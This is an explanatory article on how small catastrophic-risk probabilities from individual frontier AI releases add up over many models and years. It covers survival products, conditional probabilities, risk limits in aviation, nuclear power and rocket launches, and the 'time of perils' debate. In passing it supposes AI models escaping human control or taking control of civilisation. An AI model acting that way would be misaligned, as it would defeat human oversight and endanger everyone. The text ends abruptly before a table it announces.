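# How small catastrophic risks from individual AI releases add up over many models and years

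## What is being added up

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time, able to write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind release new ones several times a year. Researchers and the companies themselves worry that such a model could help someone build a biological weapon or attack a power grid, or could escape human control and do great harm on its own. The probability of such harm may be small for any single model, but the combined probability over hundreds of models can be large.

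Suppose developers release thirty models a year for ten years, 300 in all, and each release has a 0.1% probability of leading to a catastrophe. The probability of at least one catastrophe among them is then about 26%. Both inputs are illustrative. Thirty a year is plausible if several large developers each release several models a year. The 0.1% is a round number, and nobody has measured the actual probability.

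The same six terms come up in every calculation of this kind.

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | An event of a stated, very large severity | Mass deaths, or lasting loss of human control |
| Release | The decision to put one model into use | 30 a year, 300 in all |
| Per-release probability (*p*) | The probability that a given release leads to a catastrophe | 0.1% |
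| Annual risk | The probability of at least one catastrophe in a year | Just under 3% |
| Cumulative risk | The probability of at least one catastrophe over a stated series of releases or years | About 26% over the 300 releases |
| Ceiling (*C*) | The highest cumulative risk that someone will accept over a stated period | None until somebody chooses one |

The word "stated" in the first row matters because "catastrophic" refers to very different events in different fields. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for aircraft manufacturers, defines a failure as catastrophic if it causes multiple fatalities, normally with the loss of the aircraft. AI researchers usually have far larger events in mind. Probabilities should be added together only if they refer to events of comparable size.

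What counts as a "release" is also unclear. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that companies often use their most advanced systems internally before any customer sees them. Whether this internal use counts as a release affects the number of releases, and so the total risk.

The ceiling is a choice about how much risk is tolerable, and evidence about AI models cannot determine it. The per-release probability, by contrast, is an estimate, and the annual and cumulative risks follow from it. A cumulative risk of 26% would exceed a ceiling of 5% but not one of 30%.

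### Probabilities of events that have never happened

The 0.1% in the example is a degree of belief, a number for how strongly a person expects an event given what they know. Someone who puts the probability of a catastrophe at 0.1% expects it about as much as drawing the one red ball from an urn of a thousand, and would regard 999 to 1 as fair odds against it. Other probabilities are frequencies, such as the share of houses in a district that burn down each year, which an insurer can find by counting. No AI catastrophe has happened, so the 0.1% cannot come from counting.

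Two well-informed people can examine the same model and estimate its risk at 0.01% and 1% without either making an arithmetic error, and a single safe release will provide almost no evidence about which estimate was closer. These estimates are degrees of belief, but they still have to obey the rules of probability. Someone who thinks that each of 300 releases over ten years carries a 0.1% risk, however the earlier ones turned out, cannot also hold that the total risk is 1%, because her estimates imply a total of about 26%. The arithmetic is therefore useful even when the inputs are uncertain, because she can use it to make her view of one release consistent with her view of the decade.

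Past incidents supply little data on these risks, so estimates rest mostly on modelling and expert judgement, which are less reliable (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*). Modelling here usually means breaking a catastrophe into steps and estimating the probability of each one. In an invented example, there is a 5% chance that a capable group turns to a model for help with a biological attack during the model's lifetime, a 10% chance that the model then supplies a step the group could not have managed alone, and a 20% chance that the attack then succeeds on a catastrophic scale. Multiplying the three gives a 0.1% chance of such a catastrophe.

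Real versions of this calculation are more elaborate. Ziosi and colleagues describe a framework in which analysts choose representative attack scenarios, split each into a sequence of events, estimate how likely each event would be without AI, use a model's test scores to judge how much the model changes those estimates, and then combine the results statistically. Researchers have applied it to nine kinds of cyberattack. Breaking the problem up makes each judgement easier to make and to criticise, but it does not make the product precise, because errors multiply too. If all three invented figures above should have been twice as high, the per-release probability would be 0.8%, and the cumulative risk over 300 releases would be about 91%.

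According to *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on estimating catastrophic harm from frontier AI, analysts cannot yet list the large-scale harms whose probabilities they would need to estimate, since many are unanticipated as well as unobserved. The estimate omits any scenario that nobody has thought of, which biases the total downwards. Koessler and colleagues point out that a company required to show that a risk is below some limit also has a reason to produce a low number, and the estimation process is uncertain enough to let it do so. Experts can also overestimate risk by giving too much weight to a scenario because it is vivid. There is no record of past catastrophes against which to check either kind of error.

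Even with aviation's long record of flights and component failures, the FAA treats its probability ranges as aids to engineering judgement rather than as measurements. It warns that a numerical analysis alone is generally not enough to show that a catastrophic failure is sufficiently improbable. AI developers have much less evidence, so a per-release risk figure for an AI model is best read as a summary of somebody's argument, and its reliability depends on that argument.

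### Risk limits and capability thresholds

A risk limit has two parts, a probability and a severity, as in "no more than a one in ten thousand chance per year of an accident that kills a thousand people." Koessler and colleagues call such limits risk thresholds and find them in the rules for nuclear power, shipping, aviation and spaceflight.

A capability threshold, by contrast, describes something a model can do. If tests show that a model can do it, the developer must add safeguards or hold the model back. For instance, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk if it can give a person with only basic relevant training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI will deploy such a model only with safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. The threshold does not include a probability,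 or an estimate of how many people would try to create such a threat, how many would succeed and how many would die.

AI developers mostly use capability thresholds. METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, compared twelve published company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found such thresholds in nine. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded the same twelve companies' policies against risk-management practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it will accept, often because its policy relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable" with nothing measurable behind them. The graders deliberately chose a demanding standard and acknowledge that scoring involves judgement. They also found, with less reliance on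 judgement, that none of the twelve companies publishes probability or severity scores for the risks its policy identifies. Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026, and neither comparison covers the new version.

Regulators have largely done the same. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks companies to define risk tiers by model capabilities and lets them add risk estimates. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to describe the thresholds they use to judge whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk.

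A developer can test what a model can do, but the risk also depends on factors outside the model, such as how many people would misuse it, what resources they have, and how well society has prepared. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that a company first decide how much risk is too much, then set capability thresholds to keep risk below that level, and rely mainly on those thresholds when deciding about a particular model. They would give risk estimates a larger role if the estimates became more reliable.

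A capability threshold, though, gives no probability to add up in the example's calculation. If thirty models in a year all stay below their developers' thresholds, that is good news, but "below the threshold" might correspond to a probability of 0.001% for one model and 0.5% for another, and thirty such results do not yield an annual risk. Somebody first has to translate each result into a probability, with the kind of step-by-step model described above. Ziosi and colleagues observe that company policies tend to judge each type of risk separately, and that criteria for combining them into one verdict are often missing or only implicit. Adding up risk across models and companies goes a step beyond combining the risks of a single model, and their list of unsolved problems includes how to measure risk in a way that is "sensitive to ecosystem-level risk accumulation".

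### The unit of exposure

Every numerical limit in the older industries applies per unit of activity, such as a flight-hour or a year of plant operation. Under FAA guidance for US aviation, each catastrophic failure condition should have an average probability on the order of one in a billion or less per flight-hour. Koessler and colleagues report that in UK nuclear safety, the risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in ten thousand per plant-year (one plant operating for one year) and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between the two figures, the operator has to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Neither number is itself a law. The FAA's guidance is voluntary, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation, the UK regulator, explains in the 2026 consultation draft of its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* that most of its principles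 are guidance for inspectors.

The flight-hour and the plant-year are units of exposure, the amount of activity a probability refers to. Without one, the probability means very little. Suppose that all the aircraft of one type fly fifty million hours between them before the last one retires. A failure condition exactly at the limit of one in a billion per flight-hour has about a 5% chance of occurring during those hours. This fits the FAA's description of an "extremely improbable" failure as one that nobody expects to see in the whole operating life of all aircraft of the type. The limit also applies to each failure condition separately, so an aircraft with a hundred of them, all at the limit, would have a combined probability of failure of about one in ten million per flight-hour.

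Koessler and colleagues conclude from such comparisons that, other things being equal, a limit covering a shorter period must be stricter, because that period contains less of the overall risk. A limit of 1% per month would allow more than ten times as much risk over a year as a limit of 1% per year. They say that a limit covering fewer kinds of accident must also be stricter. US rocket launches once had separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic gas and blast. The regulator later replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three hazards combined, which is almost the same total.

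For AI the natural unit is the release, since that is when a company decides. Like a flight and unlike a plant-year, a release has no fixed length, but a flight is over in hours, while a model released this spring might contribute to a disaster three years from now. Koessler and colleagues suggest that twelve months might suit AI companies because it matches the business year, but they note that developing a biological weapon can take several years, so a twelve-month limit would miss it. In the running example, the 0.1% covers all the harm a release ever leads to, and all of it counts towards the year of the release. A separate choice, which can change the figure a great deal, is whether to count the whole risk the model poses or only what it adds to a world that already has similar models.

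## How small probabilities combine over a series of releases

Adding the probabilities of catastrophe from separate releases overstates the combined risk, because the sum counts twice any case in which two releases both lead to a catastrophe. It is easier to start with the probability that the series causes no catastrophe, which happens only if every release passes without one.

If the first release has a probability *p*₁ of leading to a catastrophe, the chance that it does not is 1 − *p*₁. At 0.1%, that chance is 99.9%. The second release then has its own chance of passing safely, 1 − *p*₂. Of the 99.9% of cases in which the first release does no such harm, 99.9% also get through the second, so the chance of getting through both is 0.999 × 0.999, or 99.8001%. Each further release multiplies the result by one more factor. The product of all the factors is the survival probability, the chance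 that no catastrophe happens over the whole series, and the cumulative risk is whatever remains:

cumulative risk = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

If 300 releases each carry an independent 0.1% risk of catastrophe, the chance that none causes one is 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 74.1%. The cumulative risk is therefore about 25.9%.

### Releases that depend on one another

Introductory accounts of this formula often include the condition that the releases are independent, meaning that the outcome of one gives no information about the outcome of another. Whether independence is necessary depends on what the *p*'s mean.

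The formula is exact, however closely the releases are connected, if each *p* is a conditional probability, meaning the probability that a release leads to a catastrophe given that no earlier release has. The derivation above uses only the rule that the chance of two things both happening is the chance of the first times the chance of the second given the first. If each *p* is instead an unconditional probability, estimated for one release without regard to what happens with the others, the formula requires independence, and without it the answer can be badly wrong.

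The product formula can overstate or understate cumulative risk when it uses each release's unconditional probability of catastrophe. For 300 releases at 0.1% each, it gives 25.9%. In one artificial case, there is a 0.1% chance that all models of this kind lead to catastrophe, and otherwise none does. Each release has an unconditional probability of 0.1%, but the cumulative risk is also 0.1%, because the releases all turn out the same way. In another artificial case, the releases are like boxes. Exactly one of 1,000 boxes contains a bomb, and someone opens 300 of them. Each box again has an unconditional probability of 0.1%, but the chance of finding the bomb is 30%.

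With conditional probabilities, it gives the right answer in both cases. Under the hidden fact, the first release has a 0.1% probability of catastrophe and every later one has zero, because a safe first release proves that the fact is benign. With the boxes, the probability rises as safe boxes are opened, reaching 1 in 701, or 0.143%, at the 300th box. Real releases fall between these extremes because they share training methods, safeguards and errors in the risk estimates.

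The conditional reading is also more natural for catastrophes. There might be no 300th release after an event with mass deaths, so a person who assigns 0.1% to the 300th release usually means 0.1% if no earlier release has caused a catastrophe. The unconditional chance that the 300th release causes the first catastrophe is lower, about 0.074%, because the previous 299 must all have been safe. Harm can also arrive years after a release, so nobody will know on the day of the 300th release whether all the earlier ones were safe. An analyst can still estimate the 300th release's risk assuming they were, and the formula requires only that estimate.

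Engineers sometimes assume independence for convenience. According to the FAA's *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2016), every method that US federal launch ranges then used to estimate the failure probability of expendable rockets assumed that each launch had the same probability of failure, independent of the others. The agency acknowledges that this is not quite true, because engineers modify rockets between flights, particularly after a failure. AI developers change their models far more between releases, so a constant, independent *p* is also a simplification for AI. Conditional probabilities can vary between releases and reflect what developers have learned from earlier ones.

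### Adding instead of multiplying

Multiplying 300 factors is awkward, but logarithms turn the product into a sum. The exact combined risk is 1 − exp(−*T*), where *T* is the sum of −ln(1 − *p*) over all the releases and *p* is the risk from each one. Here ln is the natural logarithm, and exp(−*T*) is the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power −*T*. For two releases that each carry a 50% risk, *T* is 0.693 + 0.693 = 1.386, which gives a combined risk of 75%. Adding the two probabilities directly would incorrectly give 100%.

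For small probabilities, −ln(1 − *p*) is almost equal to *p*. Its value is 0.10005% when *p* is 0.1%, and 1.005% when *p* is 1%. The cumulative risk is therefore approximately 1 − exp(−*S*), where *S* is the sum of the *p*'s. This approximation is always slightly too low because −ln(1 − *p*) is slightly larger than *p*.

Adding the probabilities can instead overstate the total risk. The union bound is the rule that the probability of at least one of several events is never more than the sum of their probabilities. It holds for unconditional probabilities however the events depend on each other, and the sum of the conditional probabilities is also an upper limit. Someone who only wants to be sure that the total stays below some level can therefore add the figures and ignore how the releases are related, though this may greatly overstate the risk. In the hidden-fact case, the bound is 30% and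 the true probability is 0.1%.

The table compares the three methods for 300 releases, with the same conditional probability for each.

| Per-release probability | Plain sum | Shortcut | Exact cumulative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.3% | 0.30% | 0.30% |
| 0.01% | 3% | 2.96% | 2.96% |
| 0.1% | 30% | 25.9% | 25.9% |
| 1% | 300% | 95.0% | 95.1% |

Adding the probabilities works well while the sum is small, when the error is roughly half the square of the sum. A sum of 10% corresponds to a true risk of about 9.5%, but a sum of 100% corresponds to only about 63%. Taking a one-in-a-thousand risk a thousand times therefore leaves about a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe. The 300% in the last row can be read as an expected number of catastrophes, though not as a probability. If releases continued after each catastrophe, 300 releases at 1% risk each would lead to three catastrophes on average.

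The second row is close to a figure in the AI literature. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a company that deploys a system and accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon with the system's help. One such decision looks minor, but 300 of them would add up to just under 3% if each added 0.01% on top of the others. That total would be the risk of someone acquiring a weapon, which is less severe than successfully using one.

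### Rocket launches

US launch regulators add up small risks. Until 2016, the FAA limited expected casualties, the average number of members of the public a launch would injure or kill, to 30 in a million for each of three hazards. It then replaced these with a single limit of 1 in 10,000. An expected value of 1 in 10,000 could mean a 1 in 10,000 chance of one casualty or a one in a million chance of a hundred. Unlike probabilities, expected casualties add exactly however the hazards depend on one another, so three hazards at 30 in a million total 90 in a million, and the FAA did not need the product formula.

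Separate limits would have allowed a launch with 30 expected casualties per million launches from each of the three hazards, but barred one with 40 from debris alone, which had less than half the total risk. The US Air Force, whose limits the FAA had originally copied, switched to a combined limit in 2010 after more than 5,000 launches. Even if all 5,000 had been at the old limit for all three hazards, the expected number of casualties over the whole series would have been 0.45.

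The FAA states the new limit to one significant figure, so an estimate of 149 in a million rounds down to 1 in 10,000 and passes. ACTA Inc., one of the companies that commented on the proposal, objected that this raised the limit by half. The FAA replied that the estimates are too uncertain for the difference to mean anything. For one flight of SpaceX's Falcon 9, two methods that the FAA considered equally valid gave failure probabilities about 40% apart. That is a fair answer about a single launch, but over a long series, launches with a true figure of 149 in a million would cause about 50% more casualties than launches at 100 in a million, even if nobody could tell the two apart for any single launch.

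The FAA also replaced the single limit covering both launch and reentry with a separate limit for each. It reasoned that a combined limit made the reentry figure depend on the probability of a failed launch. In the terms used above, the reentry risk is conditional on a successful launch. ACTA pointed out that neither limit covers a spacecraft that reaches orbit, breaks down and eventually falls back uncontrolled. The FAA agreed that it does not regulate that risk, because the law covers only deliberate reentries.

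A flight that does not reach orbit has one risk limit covering everything from liftoff to landing. According to the FAA's *Waiver of Launch Collective Risk Limit for a Near-Orbital Trajectory*, SpaceX asked for two separate limits of 1 in 10,000 for its Starship flights, which fall just short of orbit. This would double the total risk allowed per flight. A developer that had to keep each AI release under a fixed risk limit could similarly double its allowance by presenting one release as two.

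### Rising and falling risk

The examples so far use the same *p* for every release. In practice, *p* may rise if models become more capable each year, or fall if safeguards improve faster than capabilities. The table shows three invented paths for *p*, each with thirty releases a year.

| Per-release probability | Cumulative risk after 5 years | After 10 years | After 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
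| Constant at 0.1% | 13.9% | 25.9% | 36.3% |
| Starts at 0.001% and doubles every year | 0.9% | 26.5% | Over 99.9% |
| Starts at 0.1% and halves every year | 5.6% | 5.8% | 5.8% |

The doubling path starts with a *p* one hundredth of the constant path's but reaches almost the same total after ten years. The tenth year, when each release carries a 0.512% risk, contributes half of the sum of its *p*'s. After five years the total is still below 1%, and an observer who assumed those years were typical would expect less than 2% over ten. Two more years of doubling after the tenth would bring the total to 71%. The doubling cannot continue indefinitely, since *p* would exceed 100% in the eighteenth year.

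On the halving path, the first year contributes half of the total risk over all years. The *p*'s add up to at most 6% no matter how long the releases continue, and the cumulative risk never passes 5.8%. But the number of releases matters as much as the risk of each one. If *p* halved every year while the number of releases doubled, every year would contribute the same amount, and the total would keep growing.

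### The condition for long-run survival

The halving path shows that an endless series of risks need not end in catastrophe. A standard theorem about infinite products gives the general condition. If every conditional probability *p* is below one, the probability of never having a catastrophe is above zero when the sum of the *p*'s is finite, and zero when the sum grows without limit.

Both halves of the theorem follow from approximations already introduced. The shortcut always understates the risk, so the survival probability is never more than exp(−*S*). If the sum *S* grows without limit, exp(−*S*) shrinks towards zero, and so does the survival probability. If the sum is finite, then after some point in the series the remaining *p*'s add up to less than one half. By the union bound, the chance of a catastrophe after that point is less than one half, so the chance of surviving everything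 after it is more than one half. Only finitely many releases come before that point, and each has some chance of passing safely, so the chance of surviving all of them is above zero. The overall survival probability is the product of these two chances, so it is also above zero. The proviso is necessary because a single release that was certain to lead to catastrophe would make the whole product zero.

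A constant *p* fails the condition, however small it is. A *p* that falls towards zero can also fail it, if it falls too slowly. If the risk each year is 3% divided by the year's number (3% in the first year, 1.5% in the second, 1% in the third), the sum of the yearly risks grows without limit, so a catastrophe is certain eventually. If the risk is instead 3% divided by the square of the year's number, the sum converges, and the total risk over all time is just under 5%.

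"Sooner or later" can mean a very long time. On the slower of these two paths, the cumulative risk after a million years is still only about 35%. The theorem covers an endless future, not the next ten years, so a plan could meet the condition and still lead to disaster in its first decade.

### The time of perils

Philosophers disagree about whether existential risk can be expected to fall fast enough. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord (2020) defines existential risks as those that threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential, through extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, or a permanently failed world. These outcomes are more severe than many of the catastrophes AI companies plan for, and they could result from nuclear war, engineered diseases or climate change as well as AI.

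Ord's best guess is that the risk was about one in a hundred during the twentieth century and is about one in six this century. He expects it to rise further in each coming century if humanity's power continues to grow faster than its wisdom. A constant risk of one in six per century would leave about a 40% chance of surviving five centuries and a 16% chance of surviving ten. He concludes that the present period cannot last many centuries, because people will either bring the risk down to a sustainable level or destroy themselves. He thinks the first is more likely because people can reduce the risks they create.

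The sustainable level can be above zero. The essay *What is existential security* quotes a passage in which Ord supposes that the risk is 1% this century and falls by a tenth each century after that, to 0.9%, 0.81% and so on. The risks add up to 10%, and the chance of surviving indefinitely is about 90.46%. If the risk stayed at 1%, humanity would last another hundred centuries on average. Ord describes the total as a "risk budget" that people have to divide among all future generations. According to the essay, a steady risk can also be acceptable if it is low enough and the future has an end. For example, a risk of one in 100 trillion per year adds up to about 1% over a trillion years.

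Ord gives two reasons why the risk might keep falling without ever-increasing effort. Some actions, such as building institutions to manage new dangers or improving our understanding of them, reduce risk in many centuries at once. There may also be a limited number of dangerous technologies to discover, so that eventually no new ones appear.

The view that risk is high now but will drop to a low level if humanity gets through the next few centuries goes back to the astronomer Carl Sagan, who called the dangerous period the "time of perils." The philosopher David Thorstad doubts this view in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022). He notes that pessimists think the present risk is high because people have developed technologies with unprecedented destructive power. Future technologies will probably be far more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that the risk will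 rise. Anyone who expects it to fall needs to explain what will bring it down soon.

The length of the dangerous period matters because the chance of survival falls quickly while the risk is high. Thorstad assumes, for the sake of argument, a 20% risk in each dangerous century. Two such centuries leave a 64% chance of reaching safety, ten leave about 11%, and fifty leave about one chance in 70,000. He is mainly interested in the value of reducing the risk now, which also depends heavily on how long the danger lasts. Suppose that the risk in each century after the dangerous period is 0.1%. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth sixteen extra centuries of human life if the danger lasts two centuries, but only a tenth of a century if it lasts fifty. *High risk, low reward*, the later journal version of the paper, illustrates this with a person who has a 20% chance of dying each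 day. Spending heavily on survival makes sense if the danger lasts a weekend, but if it lasts a year, death is almost certain whatever the person does, and the money is better spent on enjoying the remaining time.

Thorstad then examines three arguments that the risk will fall. He thinks the argument from growing wisdom, which he finds in Sagan and Ord, gives too little detail. He says that even a world that acted as a single country would not be enough. Two countries already contain more than 15% of the world's people each, so a world government would care about fewer than seven times as many people as either of their governments does now. For a country with 5% of the world's people, the increase would be only twentyfold, and the argument needs a much larger change.

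He takes an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. In Aschenbrenner's model, existential risk rises as a society consumes more and falls as it produces more safety. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they move workers and research into safety. Under certain conditions, the risk first rises and then falls exponentially towards zero. The risk summed over time is then finite, which leaves a real chance of surviving for billions of years.

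Thorstad objects that the dangers which most worry pessimists, engineered diseases and uncontrolled AI, come from technological progress rather than consumption. The model treats the two differently, so its result might not carry over. Safety research can also create dangers. A system for deflecting asteroids away from the Earth could also send one towards it, and Ord himself thinks that developing such a system would be unwise. The model further assumes that society divides its resources optimally. In practice, countries tend to leave safety work to others, because each country pays for its own share while everyone benefits.

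The last of the three arguments is that humanity will be safer once it has settled other planets. Thorstad accepts this for natural disasters, but Ord puts the risk from those at about one in ten thousand this century, a tiny part of his total. Thorstad doubts that a colony on Mars would protect anyone against a hostile superintelligent machine. Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, criticises Thorstad's treatment of this argument but shares the worry that, without some "real game-changer," humanity's long-run prospects are poor.

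Thorstad has shown that the case for a rapid fall in risk is incomplete, but this does not show that the risk will stay high. Ord does not claim that the fall will happen by itself. They disagree about whether anyone has identified a process strong enough to cause it. The same question applies to AI releases over a period of years. The *p* of each release will fall only if safeguards improve faster than new models gain dangerous abilities, and it must fall steeply to limit the total by much. If *p* started at 0.1% and fell by a tenth each year, the sum over all time would be 30%, five times the sum if *p* halved each year.

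### Releases that lower the total

Each factor in the product formula is at most one, so each release can only raise the cumulative risk or leave it unchanged. But some releases may reduce the danger from other sources, so the safest number of releases is not necessarily zero. A model might help defenders find software flaws before attackers do, speed up vaccine development, or draw users away from an older, riskier model.

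Ord makes a similar point about technology in general. He writes that without it, the accumulated risk of natural disasters such as asteroid impacts would doom humanity. This follows from the finite-sum condition, because a constant natural risk adds up without limit. If that risk is one in ten thousand per century, the chance of such a disaster within a million years is about 63%.

The formula can include protective effects, but not through a negative *p*, since a probability cannot be below zero. The effect appears in the *p*'s of other releases, and in any background risk that has nothing to do with the releases. To find what one release contributes, compare the sum with it and the sum without it:

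net contribution = the release's own *p* − the reduction it causes in all the other terms

If the reduction exceeds the release's own *p*, the net contribution is negative. The exact calculation uses −ln(1 − *p*) in place of *p* throughout.

Suppose that the first of the 300 releases carries the usual 0.1% risk but also strengthens defences enough to cut the risk of each of the 299 later ones by a tenth, from 0.1% to 0.09%. It adds 0.1 percentage points to the sum of the risks and removes 2.99, a net change of −2.89. The cumulative risk over the series is then 23.7%, compared with 25.9% if the developer had withheld the first release and the other 299 had gone ahead unchanged. To break even, the first release would need to reduce the later risks by only about a third of one per cent. The 290th release, with only ten releases after it, would need to reduce their risk by a tenth. Protective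 effects therefore reduce cumulative risk most when they come early in a series, or when they also reduce a large background risk.

Replacement works in a similar way. If an older model would still contribute 0.06% over the rest of its life, and a new one with a risk of 0.02% takes over all its users, the release lowers the sum by 0.04 percentage points. This holds only if the older model goes out of use. If its developer has published its weights (the numerical values that make it work), copies will stay in circulation and both risks still count.

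These subtractions are easy to get wrong. Koessler and colleagues define risk in terms of harm alone and consider benefits when deciding how much risk to accept. A developer that followed this practice and also subtracted protective effects from its risk estimate would count the same benefit twice. The incentive to produce low estimates is also stronger here, because a claim that a model makes the world safer can cancel any amount of estimated harm. A protective ability may also have a dangerous use, as asteroid deflection does. A model that finds software flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers, which could increase the other terms.

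Thorstad leaves aside one much larger possible effect, which he considers too complicated a question to settle in his paper. Some writers, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom, have suggested that advanced AI could itself end the time of perils, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage every existential risk. If the suggestion is right, one release could shrink every later term at once, which might make the sum over all time finite. But that release would also have its own *p*, and handing control of civilisation to a single AI system could itself be a lasting loss of human control, which the calculation counts as a catastrophe.

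## Converting between risk per release, per year and per lifetime

A company decides on one release at a time, while forecasters usually state the risk from AI for a decade or a century. Comparing a release's risk with a forecast requires converting both to the same period. Distinguishing rates from probabilities makes the conversion easier to follow.

A hazard rate is the expected number of events per unit of time at a given moment. It has a unit, such as "per year", and no upper limit. A road junction that averages three accidents a year has a hazard rate of 3 per year, or 0.25 per month. The probability of an accident has no unit and cannot exceed one, but it always refers to a period in which the accident could happen. At this junction, the probability of at least one accident is about 22% in a month and 95% in a year. The yearly rate is twelve times the monthly rate, but the yearly probability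 is about four times the monthly one.

If the rate λ is constant, the probability of at least one event in a period of length *T* is 1 − exp(−λ*T*). If the rate changes over time, λ*T* becomes the integral of the rate over the period. For rare events, the annual rate and the annual probability are nearly equal. An annual probability of 1% corresponds to a rate of 0.01005 per year, but one of 50% corresponds to a rate of 0.693 per year.

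### From a year to a lifetime and back

Suppose that the annual risk is *a* in every year, provided that no catastrophe has happened before. The chance of getting through *T* years is then (1 − *a*) multiplied by itself *T* times, so

cumulative risk over *T* years = 1 − (1 − *a*)^*T*

To go the other way, take the *T*-th root of the survival probability. If *C* is the total over *T* years, whether it is a forecast or a ceiling, then

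annual risk = 1 − (1 − *C*)^(1/*T*)

In the running example, the cumulative risk over ten years is 25.9%, so the survival probability is 0.741. Its tenth root is 0.970, which gives an annual risk of 3.0%.

A familiar example is the "1-in-100-year" flood, one so large that a river has a 1% chance of reaching or passing it in any year. Its return period, the average time between such floods, is 100 years. In a study of how people insure against disasters, Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther's *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events* (2020) converts the 1% to a chance of about 0.0027% per day and 26% over the 30 years of a typical mortgage. Over the full 100 years the chance is 63%, so more than a third of centuries would pass without such a flood. The chance of a flood within its return period is about the same for longer periods, such as a 1-in-1,000-year flood over 1,000 years.

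By the same formula, small annual risks become much larger over a century or a lifetime. The Stern Review, the British government's 2006 report on the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1% chance of human extinction each year, or about 9.5% per century. It used this figure to give slightly less weight to future people, because they might never exist. Ord's estimate of one in six for this century, which also covers outcomes short of extinction, corresponds to about 0.18% a year. A risk of 1% a year amounts to 55% over a life of 80 years.

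| Annual risk | 10 years | 30 years | 80 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 7.7% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 26.0% | 55.2% | 63.4% |
| 2.96% (30 releases at 0.1%) | 25.9% | 59.4% | 90.9% | 95.0% |

### Common errors

The most common mistake is to multiply the annual risk by the number of years. For a flood with a 1% chance each year, this gives 100% over 100 years and 150% over 150 years, which are expected numbers of floods, not probabilities. Dividing the total risk by the number of years understates the annual risk. A 95% risk over a century is about 3% a year, not 0.95%. Multiplying and dividing are both accurate enough when the total risk is only a few per cent.

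Another mistake is to treat a return period as a schedule. Chaudhry and colleagues calculate that a flood with a 1% annual chance has, over 50 years, a 60% chance of not happening, a 31% chance of happening once, an 8% chance of happening twice and a 1% chance of happening three or more times. They also describe the gambler's fallacy, the belief that an event that has just happened is less likely to happen again soon. A homeowner who believes this may drop her flood insurance right after a flood, although next year's chance is still 1%.

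The usual problem with AI forecasts is that the period is missing or altered. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI, has put the chance that AI ends humanity at 10% to 20%. The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us* gives his period as the next 30 years. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) repeats the 10% to 20% without a period. A 20% risk over ten years would be about 2.2% a year, and a 20% risk over a century would be about 0.22% a year. A reader who has only the percentage cannot tell which is closer to what Hinton meant.

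In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote on X that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans at more than 10% "within the next decade". CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* quotes the post in full. Less than two weeks later, The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) gave a more than 10% chance of everyone being dead by the next football World Cup. The newspaper attributed this to an unnamed "whistleblower" researcher at Anthropic, and the estimate matches Hubinger's except for the period. Shortening the period from ten years to less than four raises the annual risk from about 1% to about 2.8%.

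The event can also change when someone restates an estimate. According to Axios, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes this as a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades. Things could go very badly without extinction, so the two outcomes may have quite different probabilities.

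Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, recounts the psychologist Philip Tetlock's conclusion that a useful prediction needs an objective measure and a deadline. ("P(doom)" is a common name for someone's probability that AI will destroy humanity.) Converting a risk between units requires both, plus the date of the forecast. A 5% risk "by 2100" covers 74 years if stated in 2026 but only 50 if stated in 2050.

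### From releases to years

The annual hazard rate is the per-release probability multiplied by the number of releases a year. Thirty releases at 0.1% each give a hazard rate of 0.03 per year, which is an annual risk of 2.96%. The reverse calculation is useful for checking claims. Someone who believes that the annual risk is 1%, all of it from thirty equally risky releases, has to believe that each release carries a risk of about 0.034%.

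This treats the whole risk of a model as if it arrived on the day of release. That may be true of some risks. For example, a model might escape human control as soon as it has access to the outside world. Other risks continue for as long as people can use the model, because an attacker could use it in any month. A continuing risk can be expressed as a hazard rate per model-year, much like the risk per plant-year in nuclear safety.

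Suppose that each model carries a hazard of 0.05% per model-year and that its developer withdraws it after two years. Each model then contributes 0.1% over its life, the same as before. If developers release thirty models a year, sixty are in service at any time, and together they carry a risk of 3% a year. Multiplying the thirty annual releases by 0.1% gives the same figure. The two methods agree in a steady state because the number of models in service equals the number released per year multiplied by the years each one stays in service. An analyst should use only one of them, since assigning a model 0.1% on release and another 0.05% for each year in service would count the same risk twice.

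The two methods give different results when the number of models in service is changing. In the table's scenario, developers start with no models in service, release thirty a year at even intervals for ten years, and then stop. In the last column, no model ever goes out of service.

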